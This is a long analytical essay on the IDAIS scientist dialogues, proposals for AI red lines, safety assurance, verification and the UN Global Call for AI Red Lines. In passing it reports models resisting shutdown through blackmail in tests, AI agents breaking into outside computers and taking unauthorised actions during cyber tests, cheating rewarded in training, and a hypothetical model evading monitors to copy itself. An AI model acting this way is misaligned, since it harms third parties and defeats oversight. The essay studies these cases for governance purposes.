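A line is easiest to test when it names an event that a tester can stage, such as a model running a copy of itself on another machine. But the scientists made the line on self-copying harder to test by combining ability and permission in one sentence. A tester can measure whether a model copies itself unaided, but has to ask the model to try, and that request looks like approval. The line would work better as two rules, one banning copying without permission and the other requiring developers to take extra precautions when a model exceeds a set success rate in a standard test.

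A better line on weapons would specify the people, the task and how much AI must increase their ability compared with what they can do using the internet alone. Governments might not agree on the figure, but it would be clear what they disagreed about.

Nobody can safely let a cyberattack happen to test whether it would cause serious losses. The World Economic Forum's version of the line bans breaking into computers without authorisation, so it would have been clear whether each of the 2026 incidents crossed it.

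Inspectors need records to detect power seeking. The public knows about the 2026 incidents mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic kept detailed records and published what they found, and a company that kept no records would have looked better. A red line on power seeking should therefore require companies to keep such records and show them to someone outside the company.

An inspector cannot directly test whether a model has crossed the red line on deception, but can check whether the developer monitors its models. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and an inspector could verify that this happens. A rule on self-improvement could similarly list decisions that a person must make, such as whether to start a large training run. Compliance would be easy to check, but such a rule would not have caught the cheating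 that OpenAI's training rewarded.

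## The Venice dialogue and how red lines would be enforced, September 2024

By the summer of 2024 the scientists had five red lines but no convincing way to enforce them. They took up enforcement at their third dialogue, which the Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute held in Venice from 5 to 8 September. Gillian Hadfield, who signed all of the first three statements, described the lack of enforcement to Meaghan Tobin of the *New York Times* by asking "who are you going to call?" if models began to improve themselves without human help six months later.

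The scientists wrote their statement after a day of sessions on early-warning thresholds, government safety institutes, verification and international governance. They presented it to policymakers on the second day, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, joined them that day and also signed. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* mentions former heads of state in the plural, but Robinson is the only one among the signatories.

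### Whether AI safety is a public good

The scientists argued that governments should act because AI safety is a global public good. In economics, a public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop others from benefiting. A stable climate is the usual example. Fish in the open sea are not a public good, because a fish that one crew catches is gone for the others.

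Public goods attract free riders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new safety test costs $10 million to develop and would spare each of ten countries $3 million in expected damage. The test would save them $30 million in total, but no country would develop it alone, because it would spend $10 million to save itself $3 million. Companies face the same problem because they pay for safety while most of the benefits go to other people.

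Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, find that the term "global public good" fits some parts of AI safety better than others. If careful engineering prevents a global disaster, that result is a public good, because Brazil benefits without paying and its benefit does not reduce Japan's. But the chips, money and skilled people that safety research needs are ordinary private goods. Knowledge about safety falls in between, because any number of people can use it but a company can keep it secret for a while.

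AI safety also differs from climate research in a way that matters for enforcement. One country's heavy spending on climate research can help everyone, but one careless AI developer could cause a disaster however much the others spend on safety. Economists call a good like AI safety a weakest-link good, and providing it depends more on minimum standards in every country than on generous funding from a few.

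Blomquist and colleagues warn that the label could make the leading developers seem less responsible, because no one in particular may seem accountable for a duty that everyone shares. They add that a state with enough at stake may provide a public good alone. In the example above, a country that stood to lose $15 million would pay for the test itself. The United States or China might therefore impose safety standards out of self-interest, though acting separately could also make them race harder.

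### Separating safety from the race

The scientists asked states to "carve out" AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. But the same research often advances both. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer, but also makes it a better product and possibly a better weapon. Some safety measures also require advanced AI. A government that shares its safety research may therefore help its rival catch up.

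Distrust makes this worse. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Tobin that each country fears the other will "zoom ahead" if it slows down for safety. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that American terms such as "safety case" have also served as tools of industrial policy, helping to protect certain companies and make export controls look respectable. Dong's list of suspect terms includes two of the Venice statement's central ideas, safety cases and capability thresholds.

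A complete separation is therefore unlikely, but a partial one seems possible. Governments can tell each other about accidents, or develop ways to check each other's claims, without revealing how to train a stronger model. Despite the criticism, Dong is close to the Venice position and wants Chinese, American and other scientists to work together on ways to verify safety.

### Emergency preparedness

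Under the first of the three Venice proposals, each government would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents on its own territory. The authorities would then jointly write a global contingency plan. An international body would bring them together and ensure that every country adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosures about models, and tripwires (conditions agreed in advance that trigger a response).

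Blomquist and colleagues describe two precedents for this order, nuclear safety and aviation safety, which both grew from national rules into international standards. In time, the body could also set standards for verification and make market access depend on compliance, as the scientists had suggested in Beijing.

The proposal partly addresses Hadfield's question, since a government that found a dangerous model would at least know whom to call abroad. But the scientists did not say what the contingency plan should contain, such as whether one country could demand that another shut down a data centre. They also made a much larger request for the longer term, an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe, but gave no details.

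### The safety assurance framework

The main machinery for enforcing red lines is in the proposal for a safety assurance framework. Developers would have to show their national authority that their systems will not cross lines such as the five from Beijing. How much they have to show depends on early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing. (The Shanghai AI Laboratory's "yellow line" is the same idea.)

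Above the threshold, the developer needs a safety case. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) list the arguments such a case usually makes: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm. In the version IDAIS published, the scientists asked for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The version Noema printed asks instead for a demonstration that the design "achieves a low probability of harm", and neither version gives a figure.

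Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. For models above the threshold, states could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if somebody ran it in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

### An example with invented numbers

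Suppose Canada's regulator tests whether models can copy themselves to another computer without help. It sets the red line at a 50 per cent success rate and the early-warning threshold at 20 per cent. A developer's previous model succeeded in 6 of 100 trials, and its new one succeeds in 26. The developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to copy itself, so it has to argue that its safeguards would stop an escape.

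Its safety case estimates the risk over a year of use. The developer puts the chance that the model seriously tries to escape at 1 in 10, the chance that an attempt gets past security at 1 in 50, and the chance that the company's monitors then miss the copy at 1 in 20. Multiplying the three gives 1 in 10,000, which is the highest risk the regulator accepts.

An independent auditor repeats the copying test and gets a similar result. The auditor then stages 200 escapes to test the monitors, which miss 1 in 10. That doubles the estimated risk to 1 in 5,000. The developer improves its security until only 1 attempt in 100 should get through, which brings the estimate back to 1 in 10,000, and the regulator approves the release. Singapore uses the same threshold and limit, so it accepts the auditor's report rather than ordering another. The scientists called this mutual recognition. If the model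 had succeeded in 50 trials, no safety case would have helped, because a red line allows no exceptions.

The first figure in the calculation is close to a guess, because nobody can reliably measure how likely a model is to attempt an escape. Multiplying the figures is also valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and a model clever enough to beat the security may well know how to avoid the monitors too. If every model that beat the security also avoided the monitors, the risk would be 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit.

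### The Seoul commitments

The scientists meant the framework to build on promises that companies had already made. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zhipu, undertook to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models before releasing them;
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them;
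- not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds;
- publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit in February 2025.

The companies choose their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have reached them. Bengio welcomed the commitments but said governments would need to back them with regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Venice proposal would provide that backing by giving the decision to a public authority.

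The news service MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined just before the Paris summit: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework. The other eight included France's Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Zhipu and Mistral still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Zhipu's lack of a framework is awkward for the dialogues because its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement.

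Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so the field's youth does not fully explain the low scores. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, which makes it hard to show that they broke a promise. The scores measure only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less in practice.

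The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach a red line. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, but a pledge that depends on competitors is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model "at all". The free-rider problem also recurs here, because each company is unwilling to accept safety limits that its rivals do not accept.

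The institute's seven reviewers include Stuart Russell, Yi Zeng and Robert Trager, who all signed the Venice statement, so the institute is not a neutral judge of the dialogues' ideas. But anyone can check its finding by comparing the old and new versions of the companies' policies.

### Money for verification research

The United States and China would not accept each other's audits on trust, so the third Venice proposal is for research into verification, which would let states check claims by developers and eventually by other states. A series of global funds would pay for this work and for basic safety research. Many governments and philanthropists would contribute, so that no country controlled the results.

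The two versions of the statement differ on how large the funds should become. Noema's version specifies a third of spending on AI research and development, the same share as in the Oxford and Beijing statements. The IDAIS text has only "a significant fraction".

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, inspectors have to check both that a country's declared AI projects are what it says they are and that it has no undeclared ones. The scientists in Venice named three kinds of method that could help: third-party audits, software that records what a system did, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

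### Which methods work

Audits can be done with existing technology, but auditors need access to more than public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that most outside assessments still relied on public information, and that developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of those that went further. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

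*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty software and hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives some of the ratings.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | What equipment is there | Usable now |
| Reading cloud companies' billing records | How much computing power a customer used | Usable now, one provider at a time |
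| Measuring electricity use | Whether a site is running a large cluster of chips | Usable now for rough detection |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | Near term |
| Replaying parts of a training run | Whether the developer trained the model as claimed | Needs research |
| Counting calculations on the chip | Whether a training run exceeded a limit | Needs research |
| Cryptographic approval by several parties | Whether all of them agreed to a training run | Speculative |

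In the timing method, a trusted server sends a chip a coded request and measures how long the response takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the response, but cannot make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

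*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying such methods first on American export controls, then using the experience for international agreements. This would give engineers practice, but China might not want to rely on technology the United States had developed to keep chips out of China.

Software records still need technical work. Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of small computations, but Ansari cites research that finds such proofs too inefficient for large training runs. Alternatively, the developer could save copies of the model at intervals during training so that an inspector can rerun a few stretches and check whether the results match, but researchers have yet to make this both secure and efficient. Other software can recognise AI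 training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

Chips already contain counters that record how many calculations they do, but engineers designed these for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Nvidia's H100 chip also lets an outsider verify which software it is running, but Ansari reports that this does not yet work across many chips at once, and training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands.

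The scientists did not list the methods that are closest to being ready. The RAND paper finds that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation, while methods that rely on chips, or on devices attached to them, can probably be evaded until much more research is done. A secret project needs many engineers, and any of them might talk, but they may not dare to, especially in a country that punishes people for revealing state secrets.

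Better verification would not solve every problem with the red lines. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron measurements to tell one type of missile from another. Chips and electricity are physical too, so inspectors may one day be able to measure how much computing power a country uses for AI. But the Beijing red lines concern what a model can do, which no instrument measures. Verification could prove that a developer ran a test honestly and reported the true result, but it could not rule out deception by the model if the test itself cannot.

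*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen if one caught the other cheating. In Venice, the scientists proposed responding with the same trade sanction as in Beijing, which had the same weakness against these two countries.

Companies now have their own reason to want these methods. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Ansari uses an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they had started in April 2026,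 they would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

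## The Shanghai and London dialogues, July 2025 and April 2026

After Venice the scientists met twice more. In Shanghai, from 22 to 25 July 2025, they discussed AI systems that deceive their makers and might escape control. At the Royal Society in London, from 17 to 19 April 2026, they discussed criminals and terrorists who use AI to break into computers or design pathogens. The London statement mentions loss of control once, in its second-to-last sentence.

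### What the scientists claimed in Shanghai

The main claim in Shanghai was that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", as quoted by IDAIS. Capability means a system can do something, and propensity means it tends to do it when it gets the chance. The Beijing red line on deception covered only capability. Evidence of propensity weakens a common argument in safety cases, that a model is unlikely to try to cause harm.

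The scientists backed the claim with several examples of such behaviour. Many had been reported by then. Two months earlier, for example, Anthropic had reported that a model facing shutdown in a safety test tried to blackmail its creator, according to CFR's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. Researchers usually have to stage such situations, so the results show that a model will sometimes act against its makers under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

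Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that month's events in Shanghai, finds that much of the statement repeats earlier ones but that it is more urgent, since the scientists had previously described the dangers as mostly in the future. They still expect the worst dangers to come later, writing that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) calls the statement the first global call to keep AI under human control, but this overlooks the Oxford statement of 2023.

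IDAIS lists 32 signatories. They include Xudong Pan of Fudan University, whose team ran the experiments on self-copying, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Two others came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that helps set Chinese standards for AI. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the dialogue, attended but is not on the list.

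### The three Shanghai requests

**Safety assurance.** Governments should require developers of advanced models to test them rigorously, have people attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. The scientists had asked for something similar in Venice.

**Global verifiable red lines.** Countries should agree on actions that AI must never take, and an international body should coordinate the standards and verification methods. Most of the Beijing lines ban abilities rather than actions.

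A ban on actions is easier to verify, because an inspector only has to look for evidence that something happened. But, as with the Beijing line on power seeking, the inspector depends on records and may find the evidence too late. A deceptive system might tamper with those records, so somebody has to keep them out of its reach. IDAIS's summary lists no forbidden actions, so the five Beijing lines still seem to be the only list the dialogues have produced.

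**Safe-by-design systems.** Developers usually train a model to be capable first and then add training and filters to restrain it. The scientists wanted research into systems that are safe from the start. Andrew Yao told Jin that one reason for worry is that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A mathematician can prove that a sorting program will always put a list in order, but nobody can prove anything comparable about a large language model's behavior.

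The Shanghai AI Laboratory announced some related projects a few days later. According to Concordia AI, one explores mathematical proofs that code written by AI agents is correct. Such a proof would cover the code but not the agent that wrote it. Another project is a reasoning model that gets special safety training after its basic training, an approach fairly close to the usual method. Safe-by-design AI is a research programme, and a regulator could not require it yet.

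### Officials and the World AI Conference

The dialogue ended the day before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, opened in the same city. Several signatories stayed for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave keynote speeches, and Yao, Stuart Russell and Gillian Hadfield took part in a panel.

After their technical discussions, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and senior executives of Chinese technology companies. As in Beijing, the organisers did not name the officials. Other accounts name two officials Hinton met that week. On 24 July he met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, according to TMTPOST's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks*. Chen sits on the Politburo, which is made up of the party's top 24 officials. During the conference, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science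 and technology.

It is not clear that either meeting had much to do with the statement. Yao attended the meeting with Chen, but so did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, neither of whom signed the statement. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with the officials, but the officials' published accounts do not specify which risks came up.

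At the opening of the conference, China's premier, Li Qiang, argued that humans should always control AI. His speech is weak evidence that the scientists influenced him, because Concordia AI finds its main messages very similar to those of the year before. Chinese officials could also hear worries about losing control of AI from other people. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, told the conference that AI could exceed human control once it took charge of its own training.

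### The turn to misuse in London

Ten days before the London meeting, Anthropic restricted public access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws. The London scientists evidently had such models in mind. According to the text that Tsinghua AIR published, frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

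The scientists argued that AI helps malicious people in two ways. It enables attacks by people who could not have mounted one before, and it lets attackers do more damage, for example by attacking thousands of targets at once instead of one. In biology, that could mean pathogens more dangerous than any found in nature. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, had made the same argument about biology in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*.

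They then forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year", which would endanger critical infrastructure and national security. They thought some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could keep it from harming society as a whole. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

The scientists said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate the response. No earlier statement in the series had asked named governments for so much, or in such practical detail. Some of the measures are ordinary security work, such as protecting power grids, replacing old software and rewriting code in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. The scientists also said that governments should share signs of AI-enabled attacks with each other, and that developers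 could work with police forces and Interpol to identify attackers.

### Testing, delay and open-weight models

The most ambitious measure is a legal compact on testing. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for hacking ability. A model that reached one would have to be tested before release, and its release could be delayed. The scientists wanted a compact because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. They did not say whether it should be a treaty, a set of matching national laws or something else. The Chinese text uses 契约, which can mean a contract or a covenant, so it does not specify the legal form either.

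For example, with invented numbers, the compact might set the threshold at breaking into three of ten simulated company networks without help. If a new model broke into five, the developer would have to hold it back for 60 days. During that time, companies that make browsers and operating systems, or that supply hospitals and power stations, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products. The developer would then release the model, but only customers who proved their identity could use its strongest hacking abilities, and the developer would watch for misuse.

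The last step is impossible for an open-weight model, because the developer can't check who is using it or take it back. The scientists pointed out that delay is therefore more important for open-weight models than for closed ones. The delay also has to be long enough for hospitals and power companies to install the fixes, which many of them do slowly.

Identity checks would mostly burden the American companies that sell access to the strongest closed models, while delays would matter most to the Chinese developers of open-weight models. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed a text containing both measures, though neither can commit a Chinese company to anything.

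To reduce biological risks from open-weight models, the scientists wanted developers to filter the most dangerous biological material out of the training data. Users can remove restraints that a developer adds later, but that doesn't give them access to material the model never learned. Somebody could still teach the model that material afterwards, so the scientists also wanted governments to help protect the most worrying data on pathogens. They admitted that filtering would only delay misuse.

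Filtering would probably work less well against hacking. Dangerous virology is a small part of biology that most users would not miss. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing or repairing the program, so a developer could hardly remove one skill without damaging the other. This may be why the scientists proposed filtering only for biology.

They also recommended checks outside the models. They wanted governments to coordinate compulsory screening of orders to companies that make DNA, which typically means checking the customer and comparing the order with known dangerous sequences. A new pathogen designed by AI might not resemble any of those sequences, so screening needs to improve as the models do. Governments would also get early access to models that might help people make pathogens, and would oversee the more dangerous ones more strictly, as they do with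 laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

The English text puts the amount at risk at "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese text puts it at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is presumably a translator's mistake, though a surprising one in a text meant to get two governments to agree on a danger.

### How the cyberattack forecast has held up

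The forecast runs until April 2027, and people could dispute the result because the scientists did not define minimal capacity or specify which state-level capabilities they meant. A fair test might be whether someone with little skill or money has done something that used to take a government's resources.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 80 attacks in 2025 in which AI use was established or credibly suspected, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in 79 of the 2026 cases (45 per cent), up from 13 (16 per cent) in 2025. These figures count published reports, so some of the increase may come from investigators looking harder for AI. About half of the cases since 2023 have the tracker's highest evidence grade.

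Some of the cases from late 2026 involve the kinds of target that the scientists worried about:

- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).
- Attackers got into an internet provider's subscriber records and planted malicious code on three servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft linked the attack to an AI hacking tool called CyberStrikeAI, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports.
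- The same tool, running 44 AI agents, appeared in a campaign against Japan, one of three that a security company analysed in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).
- India's national cyber agency warned that AI-assisted attacks were causing unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

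In December the FBI also warned that hackers were using AI agents against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026).

The scientists were therefore right that there would be some damage. It is harder to say whether they were right about who would cause it, because a successful attack doesn't show how skilled the attackers were or whether a government was behind them. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters". This suggests that attacks now take less work, but not necessarily that the attackers are less skilled, since skilled hackers can also use agents this way.

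The best evidence about attackers with few resources comes from a laboratory test by the Dutch cyber security centre. A hacking tool called ARTEX took over a server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). Almost anyone can afford that, but the server was running outdated software, and attackers have never needed a government's resources to break into a neglected server.

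This also gives some support to the security experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), who argue that established security practices can largely control the threat. An up-to-date server might well have withstood the Dutch test. Their argument is weaker against models that find previously unknown flaws, since there is no update to install until somebody else finds the flaw.

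Intelligence officials came to much the same view as the scientists. In June the cyber officials of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand called for urgent action, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026). *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reports that they expected models capable of overwhelming the defences of governments and businesses within months. In late August more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of a "limited window" to prepare, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. These warnings show that the forecast was mainstream, but they add less evidence for it than their number suggests, because everyone was reacting to the same few models.

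By early December 2026, the forecast looked about half right. Attackers were using AI to do work that once took skilled people, and had reached critical infrastructure. No public case clearly showed an amateur with a state's abilities, and nobody had used AI to shut down a country's hospitals or power grid. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, also treats the first major attack of this kind as still to come.

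### Red lines in the two statements

The London statement contains no red lines and does not use the phrase, although red lines were one of the three requests in the previous statement.

| | Shanghai, July 2025 | London, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | AI systems that deceive people and escape control | People who use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks |
| Limits on AI | Bans on actions that AI must never take | Thresholds of ability |
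| Effect of reaching a limit | None allowed to reach it | Testing and a delay, which may be temporary |
| Who would coordinate | An international body | Governments and developers, led by the United States and China |
| Loss of control | Some systems already undermine their makers' control | One of the "risks ahead" |

Both subjects of the London dialogue were already on the Beijing list, which IDAIS published in 2024 as a set of outright bans. In London the scientists proposed letting a developer release a model with advanced hacking abilities once defenders had had time to prepare, which is a retreat because a red line would not allow the release.

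The London threshold may also be more useful. Several released models had probably crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks by 2026, so a government that adopted that line would have had to order companies to withdraw products that many people relied on. A government could apply the London threshold to the next model without affecting those already on sale. The London scientists were also firmer about the law. They wanted a binding compact, while companies had so far made only voluntary promises.

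### Why the subject changed

One explanation is that rivals find it easier to agree about a shared outside enemy. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to shut down its hospitals, and neither has to give up anything to prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1968 to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries while keeping their own. More recently, in biology, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association called on countries to make preventing non-state actors from misusing bioscience a shared priority, in a joint statement published by NTI.

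The focus on non-state actors also kept state-backed hacking out of the London statement. The subject was awkward because Chinese scientists could hardly have signed a text that discussed China-linked hackers. *UK must brace for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 22 April, three days after the meeting, the head of Britain's cyber security agency warned of more attacks linked to hostile states. *Cyber agencies warn organisations to guard against China-linked covert networks* (Tabahriti, 2026) reports that the next day, agencies from Britain and eight other countries, including the United States, told organisations how to defend themselves against networks used by China-linked hackers.

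The English and Chinese versions of the statement define non-state actors slightly differently. The English version describes them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, while the Chinese version describes them as actors without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks for a government would therefore be a non-state actor under a literal reading of the English definition, but not under the Chinese one.

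This is a serious gap if the aim is to prevent attacks on power grids. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) describes how state-backed hackers are using AI to attack faster and on a larger scale. Identity checks and delayed releases would do little to stop a government that has its own developers or can get early access to a model.

The less flattering explanation is that the scientists set aside the harder question of what AI systems must not do on their own. A government could carry out every London measure without answering it. In Shanghai they had written that some systems already undermine their makers' control. Nine months later, in London, they listed loss of control among future risks, although nothing had happened in between to make it less urgent.

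The scientists probably still agreed about loss of control, since the same four conveners had signed the Shanghai statement on that subject. They may have doubted that governments would act on it. But there are reasons to think that loss of control can also unite rivals. At the World AI Conference, Hinton argued that countries share a wish to prevent an AI takeover, and he proposed a coalition of safety institutes to work on making AI benevolent, separately from making it more intelligent. No government benefits if its own AI escapes. In July 2026, three months after London, President Xi spoke publicly about loss of control. According to DigiChina, this was his first known mention of it in connection with AI. It is uncertain what he meant, but the subject was clearly not forbidden in Beijing.

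The timing probably explains more than either of these theories. The scientists met ten days after Anthropic judged a model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking skills, and they described cyberattacks as the most acute danger. Governments could also start on most of the measures immediately, whereas they still lacked a good way to verify red lines. Some measures would help with loss of control too. A model that can break into any computer can more easily escape from its developer, so a threshold for hacking ability would apply to some of the models that worried the scientists in Shanghai.

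Even so, the London statement's narrower focus left out something important, which is how to contain a model while testing it. The London scientists wanted more testing of models for hacking ability, and most of their measures concern what happens when a model reaches the public. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during such tests, without any malicious person directing them, and some of the models had not been released. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents in its own cyber tests, according to Dong.

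Other scientists took up that problem in October. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), with 420 signatories, treats the break-ins as a failure of both the models' behaviour and ordinary security. The signatories want developers to disconnect models with strong hacking skills from the internet by default. They also want an international body to set containment standards and record every failure.

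## The Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations, September 2025

Two months after the Shanghai dialogue, red lines, previously discussed in closed meetings, became the subject of a public campaign. On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in New York at a high-level UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. More than 200 people had signed the letter, urging governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026.

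The letter was an appeal to the UN and its members. No UN body voted on it, and Ressa does not represent a government.

### The organisers and the text

According to the launch announcement, the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), three organisations led the campaign with 20 partners: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI; and CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group. The work took seven months, though some of the team had thought they could finish within ten days of the Paris summit in February, one organiser recalled under the launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*.

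The Global Call for AI Red Lines has fewer than 200 words, most of which describe dangers, including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of "meaningful human control". It ends by asking governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that the lines are operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". "Operational" presumably means precise enough for a regulator to apply.

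The signatories wanted the agreement to build on promises companies had already made, such as those at the Seoul summit. The organisers wrote in the launch post that a company could still set its own thresholds too high, or set none, which put more careful companies at a disadvantage.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the call, although the Oxford statement had warned of existential risk two years earlier. The organisers hesitated but left it out because including it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They also found that policymakers understood "losing control" more easily, and most of the worst scenarios begin with a loss of control.

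### Who signed

At the launch, the organisers counted more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By the end of July 2026, the Global Call for AI Red Lines listed more than 300 individuals, more than 90 organisations, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The last figure is slightly too high because it seems to include three people whose organisations won the Nobel Peace Prize, rather than they themselves: Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) when it won, and two scientists from the UN climate panel.

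Most of the laureates are not AI specialists. They include the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who helped develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The former leaders include Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Enrico Letta of Italy. Emanuel Adler, the political scientist who called Pugwash a "switchboard", also signed. Anyone can apply to be added, so the full list also contains students, schoolteachers and a parish priest.

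**Chinese signatories.** Going by the affiliations in the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* and on the campaign's front page, nine of the prominent signatories work in mainland China:

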